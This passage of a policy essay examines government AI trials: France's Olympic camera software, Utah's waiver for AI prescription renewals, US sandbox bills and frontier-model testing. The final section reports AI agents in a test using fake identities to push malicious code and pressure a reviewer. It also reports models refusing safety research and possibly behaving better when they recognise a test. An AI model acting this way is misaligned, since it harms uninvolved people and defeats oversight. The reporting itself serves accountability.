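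The biggest gap concerns events the software missed, which don't appear in alert figures. To count them, somebody has to watch a sample of the footage or stage incidents. The committee repeatedly asked for sampling, but only some operators did any, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to leave bags or walk into closed areas to test whether the software detected them. These tests would have been cheap and posed no risk to the public.

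The law was partly to blame. The RATP considered testing crowd surges with its own staff in a closed station, but was discouraged by doubts about whether Article 10, which was meant to protect the public, allowed it. When a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables on three nights during the Olympics, the police considered using the software but held back because they doubted that the same limits allowed it. A person identified the animal by watching the footage.

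Publication lets readers check the operators' arithmetic. The SNCF said that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct. Given its figures for objects and overcrowding, that would mean at least 685 were correct intrusion alerts. But its totals for all six events, which presumably include the Olympics, show only 660 correct intrusion alerts. Either at least one of these figures is wrong or the SNCF changed its definition of "correct".

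### Posters that people didn't notice

Article 10 required operators to tell the public in advance, unless circumstances prevented this or doing so would defeat the purpose. The SNCF put up 150 posters and the Paris police 40, with codes linking to more information. The committee accepted that the posters shouldn't show the cameras' exact position, because this could lead to vandalism or help people avoid detection. But it found the posters too small, and its members often saw passers-by miss them. It also thought that few people would understand the term "augmented video protection".

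During the Olympics, only 32 people looked at the SNCF's web page about the experiment. In a survey of 1,005 people that the committee commissioned in December 2024, 61% had heard of the experiment, but only about one in five said they knew exactly what it was. Of those surveyed, 81% supported AI cameras that detect risky situations without identifying anyone. The survey is stronger evidence that the public supports the idea than that people accepted this particular test, since most of them didn't know exactly what it involved.

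The Paris police prefect signed the order for the start of the Olympics on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony, but did not publish it until five days later. The committee accepted that the delay was an administrative mistake, but noted that it had made the order harder to challenge in court.

People in front of the cameras had no right to object to the analysis of their images. EU law might give them more protection in a future test, but the committee doubted that such software counts as high-risk under the AI Act. It saw the software as improving the result of work a person had already done. This view seems wrong, because the software's main purpose is to alert operators to images they haven't looked at yet.

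### Plans to continue

Many officials supported keeping the software before they had seen the evaluation. In September 2024 the Paris police prefect told members of parliament that he strongly favoured renewing the experiment and that the police would push for it. The government's plan for the legacy of the Games had also included using new security technology at later events.

This supports a warning from the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2023), which told members of parliament that the bill would legalise the technology under the label of an experiment. The group later told the committee that the Games were a pretext. Sandra Regol, who later joined the evaluation committee, similarly called the trial a "pseudo-experiment" in a lower-house debate because it would continue long after the Games (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du mercredi 22 mars 2023*, 2023). The CNCDH's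 *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), a unanimous opinion from the national human rights commission, described the experiment as a new stage in the surveillance of public space.

Supporters can reply that anyone who runs a pilot hopes to continue it, and that they had practical reasons to want this. The SNCF has tens of thousands of cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. It has to set up a security perimeter around about 14,000 abandoned objects a year, which often disrupts trains. But a pilot is a real experiment only if a bad result could change the decision about whether to continue. Article 10 required an evaluation but didn't say what result would count as failure.

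In *Rapport d'information*, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) reviewed the experiment for the upper house in February 2025, a month after the date on the evaluation. According to the Sénat summary, the results were too limited to justify either making the software permanent or abandoning it. The summary gave several reasons for an extension, including that all the users had welcomed the technology.

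This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but a worrying way to run experiments. If good results lead to permanent use and unclear results lead to an extension, operators risk nothing by measuring little. A longer test in normal conditions could be informative, but only if somebody counts the missed events this time.

### How the experiment ended

The government had an amendment passed that extended the experiment to 2027, as the MP Mickaël Bouloux recounts in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, a written question to the interior minister. The amendment was part of a transport security bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au renforcement de la sûreté dans les transports* (2025), which got its final vote on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the experiment was due to end.

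The Conseil constitutionnel struck down the extension on 24 April because an amendment must have at least an indirect link to the original bill, and this one had none (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The objection was procedural and did not concern false alerts or privacy. The remaining provisions became the *Loi n° 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025* (2025).

The evaluation informed politicians but didn't bind them. Senators relied on it when they described the evidence as thin, yet parliament then voted to continue the experiment. The end date had more effect. Because Article 10 expired automatically, supporters needed a new law to continue, and when that law failed, the police and transport operators lost their permission to use the technology. The London police faced no such deadline and needed no vote, so they could continue despite the critical Essex study.

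### The 2030 Winter Games and beyond

The extension soon returned in Article 35 of a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in France. The government's Olympic delegation had argued that the software would help guard large, unfenced mountain areas. In a committee debate at the Assemblée nationale, however, one supporter noted that the extension would end in 2028, before the Games. The supporter defended this end date by saying that experiments shouldn't go on forever, and also said that the first one had been too short.

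Both points are fair, but an extension to 2028 would also require parliament to decide what to do next as another Olympics approached, when refusing would again be hard. In 2023 the MP Léo Walter asked for an earlier end date, saying in the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023) that he was used to seeing experiments become general practice without systematic evaluation.

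Politicians have also used the experiment as a model for surveillance in shops and on public transport. A report to the Assemblée nationale on a bill to allow similar software in shops borrowed the safeguards in Article 10 and presented the bill as a continuation of France's approach to the 2024 and 2030 Games. The safeguards are worth copying, but the purpose has changed from preventing terrorism and serious injury at major events to preventing property crime. The evaluation offers little support for this new use, since theft was not among the eight events the software was allowed to look for. Another bill, in the Sénat, promotes automated video analysis on public transport, citing violence and harassment, which the software wasn't allowed to look for either.

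The ban on facial recognition may also come under pressure. SNCF operators told the committee they would like to add four uses beyond the eight permitted events, including automatic real-time searches for people. Jusquiame (2026), in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, reported for the news site Mediacités in October that Toulouse had tried a controversial video analysis program. The article quotes a speaker who says the technology is ready to pick out a person in the street from a photograph, if the law ever allows it.

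## Regulatory waivers for AI testing in the United States

The French parliament passed a law specifically to allow the Olympic camera experiment. Several American legislatures have instead each passed a general law that lets officials decide, company by company, which existing rules to relax. A regulatory waiver is an authority's time-limited promise not to apply a rule to a company during a test, or to reduce the penalties for breaking it. In return, the company accepts conditions and reports its results.

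American states first used regulatory sandboxes mainly for financial products. Nabil's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (2024) counted at least eleven states with sandboxes, but reported that many American schemes had trouble attracting applicants and turning their findings into wider reform. Utah's AI scheme, however, has plenty of applicants. The state's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, mentions about 40 new proposals.

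### Utah's AI office

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce. The Office can let a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with" that use. The head of the agency that regulates the field also has to sign, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

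An agreement must set out the limits on the test, the safeguards, which rules are relaxed, and what the company has to tell consumers and report to the state. The Office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the Office can extend it twice.

Lawmakers added the requirements on consumer disclosure and reporting in 2026. They also loosened the rules on the scope of a test. An earlier text of the Act on FindLaw seems to require limits on the number of users and the area of the test, but the current text says only that an agreement "may" include them.

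The Office posts every agreement online, with its dates and the rules it relaxes. The Act requires only a yearly report to a legislative committee on the Office's findings, its agreements and the laws it recommends. Disclosure of the full terms therefore depends partly on the Office's policy. If a future director stopped posting agreements, outsiders would have to request them under the state's public records law.

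### What Doctronic may do

Doctronic is a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. It asked Utah to let its AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. A renewal works like this:

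1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescription records.
3. The chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit medical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor.

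The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists about 190 drugs that the AI may renew.

Utah's licensing division promised not to take action against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise these renewals. It also promised not to discipline doctors whose names appear on the prescriptions merely for relying on the AI. Patients kept their right to sue.

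One of the waivers is hard to justify. Utah normally requires telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI. Doctronic had promised to log every decision, so the information should exist, and a patient harmed by a bad renewal would need it. Privacy laws still apply and may give patients another way to get it.

Doctronic has to tell users that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the Office. It also has to notify patients about the programme and get their consent. But it doesn't have to disclose that the state has set aside its licensing rules. Like participants in the British ICO's sandbox, Doctronic needs official permission to publicise its participation.

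### When doctors stop checking

Doctors check the AI less as the pilot goes on. Under the original agreement, a doctor would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor would review every decision afterwards. Doctors would then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase. Utah set a minimum in a later agreement with Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs an agreement rate above 98% in the first phase and above 99% in the second.

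Doctronic reports every month to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy on the requests its AI accepted and declined, the agreement rates, complaints and any harm it learns of. It must also submit a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after the launch, the Office said it had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them later.

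### The first results

In May 2026 the Office published results from the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and agreed with the AI in most of them, which brought the share of recommendations accepted by at least one doctor to 97%. The AI sent the other 28 requests to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in about nine.

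*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable" and quoted the 97% figure without the 91%. The higher figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor saw only the disputed renewals, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. In a fairer check, the second doctor would also review a sample of renewals that the first had approved. If Legion's agreement counts in the same way, even 97% would be too low to pass its first phase.

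However, someone can want a laboratory result without thinking a renewal is dangerous. Doctronic had rated the risk from each disagreement reported by the time of the Office's update as "minor-to-moderate" at worst.

The sample was also small. If Doctronic had handled 250 requests, the number of patients originally planned for this phase, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals. Even if none of them had caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.7%. The reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, so the Office has since started an independent review.

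Readers can also use the published agreement to check an earlier claim. When the state announced the pilot, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's statement that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The company's proposal, attached to the agreement, traces this figure to a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study is weak evidence about renewing long-term medication.

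### The board that found out late

The state signed the agreement in October 2025 but didn't announce the pilot until 6 January 2026. In a letter on 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the system only once patients could use it. The board asked for an immediate suspension, arguing that each refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. It gave 6 January as the date of the agreement, so it apparently still didn't know about the October signing. Yet Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its performance results with the board.

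Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, said in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that officials had essentially told members "you don't have a say in it".

The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day, officials pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan. They described the board as advisory and invited it to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. They also criticized its members for writing the letter outside a public meeting, though the officials themselves had not told the board about the pilot before its launch.

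The doctors' reviews were a good reason not to stop the pilot at once, but they didn't address the board's complaint that nobody had consulted it.

Outside critics disagreed about how far the state should go. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported a suspension and warned that busy doctors might approve whatever the AI recommended. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, isn't opposed to AI prescribing but wants AI to meet standards like those for licensing doctors. His article, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

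Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, was more sympathetic. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, she argued that the pilot deserved serious analysis because many patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor. But she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes its tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny. The state's slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group, so officials were at least willing to take advice from a critic.

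### Changes to the pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed several changes on 6 May, just over two weeks after the board's letter. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticised the inclusion of flecainide and other drugs. The memorandum also recommended screening patients for signs of bleeding before renewing blood thinners.

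The Office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. It also changed the rule for reducing doctors' checks. The pilot could previously reduce checks after 250 prescriptions in total, so prescriptions for allergy tablets could have led to fewer checks on blood thinners. Each group of drugs now has to reach 250 separately, and the Office still has to approve each reduction.

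The memorandum also covered liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for renewals in the pilot. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover. These rules don't settle whom a court would hold liable. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that judges haven't worked that out, mostly because nobody has brought them the question.

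Critics also wanted Doctronic to check each patient's full medical record. The Office conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. But it worried that requiring this would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who declined both why.

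The Office justified this softer rule partly by arguing that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum recommends a blood test for patients renewing chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. Anyone can spot the inconsistency because both documents are public.

Publication helped critics change this test while it was still running, which was rarely possible in the London camera trials. But officials could have published the drug list before the launch and heard the same objections to flecainide before any patient could renew it.

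### The federal rules Utah can't waive

The agreement relaxes only state rules, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices nationally. Public Citizen cites legal scholars who think prescribing software probably counts as a device. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

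If so, Doctronic has something close to a federal waiver, but without published conditions or an end date. The public can criticize Utah's agreement much more easily than an agency's informal decision to do nothing.

### Texas

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle has pointed to Texas as another state with a programme like Utah's. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, set up a sandbox under the state's Department of Information Resources. A company can test a system for up to 36 months without a licence it would otherwise need, and the department can extend the test for good cause. Any agency whose rules are affected must also approve the test.

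An applicant must describe the system and its intended use, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it would deal with harm. It must also show that it complies with any federal AI laws that apply. During the test, the applicant reports every quarter on the system's performance, its risks and user feedback.

Most of this information goes only to the state. The department must keep confidential any intellectual property, trade secrets and "other sensitive information", a category vague enough to cover a lot. In its annual report to the legislature, the department must include the number of participants, the overall performance and impact of their systems, and any recommended changes to the law. The Act doesn't require it to name the companies or list the rules waived for each one.

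If Texas followed only these minimum requirements, it could approve a pilot like Doctronic's and tell lawmakers little more than that the sandbox had gained a participant. Doctors would then have no drug list to criticise. But Texas is stricter than Utah in one respect, because its sandbox can't waive the Act's own bans, which cover AI built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

### The SANDBOX Act

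Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to create a similar scheme for federal regulations. A company would apply for a waiver to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would pass the request to the agencies responsible for the rules. Each agency would normally have 90 days to decide, and would be treated as agreeing if it didn't respond. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House office, which could overrule the agency.

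A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The White House office would report to Congress every year and recommend which rules to change permanently. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill by late 2026.

Cruz argues that outdated rules hold American developers back in their competition with China. Nabil argues more generally that AI sandboxes let regulators watch how a rule affects companies and consumers, then improve it. Nabil also notes that federal sandboxes are hard to run because responsibility for American financial rules is divided among many agencies. A single office for applications would help. A statute could also make the scheme last longer. The federal consumer finance regulator set up a sandbox by its own decision in 2019 and let it expire in 2022, after a change of administration.

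*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report by Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the bill as an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Federal agencies can already grant some exemptions. The road safety agency, for example, can exempt a limited number of vehicles from safety standards after giving the public notice and a chance to comment. But it would be new for one White House office to overrule agencies across so many fields.

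The criticism that the bill is too broad is persuasive. A company could seek relief from a rule that hindered an AI product even if the rule had nothing to do with AI, such as one on lending or medical devices. As companies add AI to more products, more rules would qualify. A ten-year waiver is also hard to describe as a test.

Another problem is that if an American agency missed its deadline, its own rule could be waived by default for two years. Nobody at the agency would have given a reason for the waiver that the public could examine. Under the EU's AI Act, a real-world test can also begin by default when an authority is late, but that approves only one test plan, usually for six months.

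### Who may make exceptions to the law

People may object to a waiver's secrecy or to the authority behind it. An agency can address the first objection by publishing the terms, reasons and results while keeping source code private, and it can invite comments before the test starts.

Publication can't show that an executive office should have the power to suspend a legislature's rules. Utah's lawmakers had reserved prescribing for licensed professionals. Even if the Office had published the whole Doctronic agreement a year in advance, the board could still have asked why officials in a commerce department could set that rule aside.

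The Office's best answer is that the legislature gave it this power and can take it back. The waivers are temporary, and most of the Doctronic agreement is a promise not to enforce certain rules. Agencies often have to decide which violations to pursue anyway. Lawmakers could also have objected in their 2026 session, which began after the pilot became public, but they expanded the programme instead. The Better Utah Institute explains that the amendments extended it beyond state agencies to bodies such as courts.

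However, voting for a general procedure is different from voting to let software prescribe drugs. The Act covers any industry and does not list any laws that the Office must leave in force. Concern about executives suspending laws also predates AI. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 condemned the king for doing so without Parliament's consent, and the Texas constitution allows only the legislature to suspend laws. Courts may have to decide whether the Texas legislature can delegate that power to a department, and the department could not settle that question by publishing more.

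The problem is smaller when the body that made a rule also relaxes it. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, made exceptions to its own rules by setting up a sandbox that let firms owned by non-lawyers provide some legal services.

A legislature could get closer to this by listing the laws that officials may never waive, or by requiring its own approval for waivers that affect people's health or liberty. It could also vote directly on whether software should provide medical services. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

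## Government testing of frontier AI models

A statute lets Utah's officials end Doctronic's pilot at any time. The British and American bodies that test frontier models have no comparable legal power. They can't demand a model before its release or stop a company from selling it, so they depend on cooperation that companies may withdraw. They also have a better argument for secrecy than the police or the welfare agencies, because a detailed account of what a model can do may help someone cause harm.

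### How the two institutes get access

The British government founded its institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Leading companies voluntarily let it test their models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have memorandums of understanding with the government that commit them to work with the institute, according to AISI, and Google DeepMind has a research partnership with it. Courts usually can't enforce memorandums of understanding.

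The American counterpart also began as a safety institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Dinner (2026) reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that President Trump had ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence".

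CAISI relies on agreements too. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The next month Trump ordered a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

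In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse government requests. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to partners vetted by the government after the administration asked it to, although a White House official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The press learned of OpenAI's plan from a memo to staff, in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

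When officials informally ask a company to hold back a model and the company agrees, the request is hard to contest because there may be no decision to publish, and nobody outside can ask for the reasons. Utah's agreements to waive rules, by contrast, are public, so anyone can read them and see who signed.

### What they test for

The institutes look for help with biological weapons, skill at breaking into computers, and signs that a model might escape its operators' control.

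For biology, testers can ask a model sensitive questions and record whether it answers and in how much detail. They can also measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with and without the model. The American centre invited comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is draft guidance for measuring uplift. For cybersecurity, testers set the model puzzles or let it attack a simulated network, called a cyber range. To study loss of control, they watch whether a model deceives people, sabotages its own work or goes beyond its instructions.

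In November and December 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. But all the evaluations of individual models that the American centre has listed since then are of Chinese models.

### A Chinese model, tested in public

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of these. Z.ai, a Beijing-based company, released the model with open weights on 16 June 2026, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's permission and had no privileged access to protect. The report is dated 8 July but quotes a stock market valuation from 17 July, so CAISI either revised it later or got one of the dates wrong. Either way, the public had the results within weeks of the model's release.

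CAISI disclosed the exact version of the model, the hardware and most of the settings. It also repeated two of Z.ai's own tests to check that it had set the model up correctly. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacking known software flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive: security puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
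| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The other three models are American, and CAISI tested them with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary users can't do. It therefore publishes some of what it learns about American models, but only to compare them with a Chinese one.

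PortBench is the only test in the table that CAISI keeps private. Mythos Preview beat GLM-5.2 by 14 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 38 on PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench because models have seen public test questions during training, or because PortBench is harder. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Test questions are less useful once models have seen them, which is a good reason to keep them secret even if publishing them would pose no danger.

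But outsiders can't repeat a private test, and CAISI's superiors have a stake in the results. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates", according to NIST. Results from a second tester can help check CAISI's. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. This broadly agrees with CAISI, which had compared GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months before GLM-5.2.

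The results on safeguards are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing attacks but gave no reason for doing so. With only ten tasks, a model that refused a quarter of such requests on average would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so readers can't tell whether its advice would work.

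CAISI compared its findings with Z.ai's claims, but its report has no section for recommendations or for a reply from the company. That makes it less useful to anyone who wants to know what should happen next. There may be little to recommend, though, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### What AISI publishes

The British institute has published more about American models. In April 2026 it released findings on the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview. It also worked with CAISI on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a Chinese model. Its developer, Moonshot AI, had made the model available on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes described the release of the weights as still to come, so they seem to have published while a warning could still have made a difference.

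In one study of loss of control, AISI researchers looked for signs that four models would sabotage AI safety research and confirmed none, according to a summary by Nexairi. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research at all. The researchers also checked how often the models remarked, without prompting, that they might be in a test. This matters for the main result because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

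The study came out in April 2026, more than four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. That is fast by academic standards but too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model at launch. AISI took even longer to publish an overview of its work, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which was its first public analysis of trends and drew on two years of tests.

### A test that reached real people

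In July 2026 one of AISI's tests affected people who had no part in it. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, explains that the institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

In ten of the runs, AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

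AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI also disclosed that Mythos 5 had 43 runs and Sol had 35. If each run used one model, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its runs (21%) and Sol in one (3%).

These rates are limited evidence about ordinary use. An agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and reused, so the runs weren't independent. Mistakes in the instructions for some runs also suggested to the agent that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI said these mistakes didn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes broke the rules even with correct instructions.

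The report is unusually frank for a government document. AISI conceded that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that nobody was monitoring the agents' actions as the test ran. It stressed that it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. The people the agents approached were unwitting subjects of a government experiment, like many of the pedestrians in the police trials in Cardiff and London.

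Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, where much of this happened, and worked with it to notify users and remove what the agents had left behind. It then published a summary and, as Pinsent Masons notes, a 35-page technical report. This order makes sense because the people affected could protect themselves before the story drew attention to them. The process took only a week, whereas the Home Office had known of possible bias in the police database for much longer before it told anyone.

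AISI promised to justify internet access case by case, monitor tests as they run, check that tasks are solvable and audit past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an outside review by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, but the two had not yet agreed on the review's scope. The review matters because AISI was investigating its own mistake.

According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. This seems unlikely in AISI's case, because AISI had to admit that it had lost track of its own experiment.

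Publication also revealed a useful disagreement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were better at recognising tests. If they were recognising tests, a clean result would be falsely reassuring, so the answer matters to anyone relying on government tests.

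### The model that AISI did not receive

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The company announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model. Neither Anthropic nor the British government disclosed that the company had bypassed AISI, which it had never done before. The public learned this about a week later from the Financial Times, whose story Jones (2026) summarised in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

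The Cabinet Office responded that AISI was continuing to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", but did not say whether AISI had tested this model.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave no reason for its decision and didn't link it to the incident a month earlier, in which AISI had embarrassed the company. The timing made it natural to wonder whether Anthropic was retaliating. Other companies were still giving AISI early access.

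A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. An official said that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the American government to widen access as quickly as possible.

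The security argument is reasonable. If a model can find weaknesses in software the government depends on, officials should repair them before more people have the model. But AISI was testing the same kinds of danger for an allied government, and Britain also had systems to protect. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future, which would have left other countries relying on an American process they couldn't examine.

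On 12 October the British government said that AISI would keep its early access after all. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited close work with the United States but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last. He said that a country that relied on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

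Both governments could have been open about this dispute without revealing anything about Mythos 5.1. AISI could have announced on launch day that it hadn't tested the model. It could do this for every major release by keeping a public list of which models it tested before launch, which it tested afterwards and which it never received. The list would also make it harder for a company to benefit from AISI's reputation without submitting its riskiest model.

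### Less news from Washington

The American centre has meanwhile become harder to follow. In October The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. By November its staff were reporting to the White House, it had no permanent leader and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre has since issued the draft on uplift, which gives guidance on how to run a test but doesn't disclose what the government's own tests found.

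The administration's own review of new models is even less transparent. It covers only closed models, which their developers tightly control, and in August it was unclear whether the White House would ever release the details (TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026). The public can therefore read much more about Chinese models that anyone can download than about how the government reviews American models before their release.

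### When the finding itself is dangerous

Testers of frontier models have a better excuse for secrecy than a company that wants to protect its commercial position. It goes like this:

1. A test for a dangerous ability succeeds when the model produces something dangerous, such as a working attack on real software.
2. A report complete enough for outsiders to check would let them repeat the test and obtain the dangerous result.
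3. Nobody can take the information back, and repairs may take months or years.

Police can publish a camera system's error rate without revealing its alert threshold. But when a government test finds that an AI model has dangerous abilities, the evidence needed to prove it may be what an attacker wants. The people harmed by a leak would also have had no part in the test.

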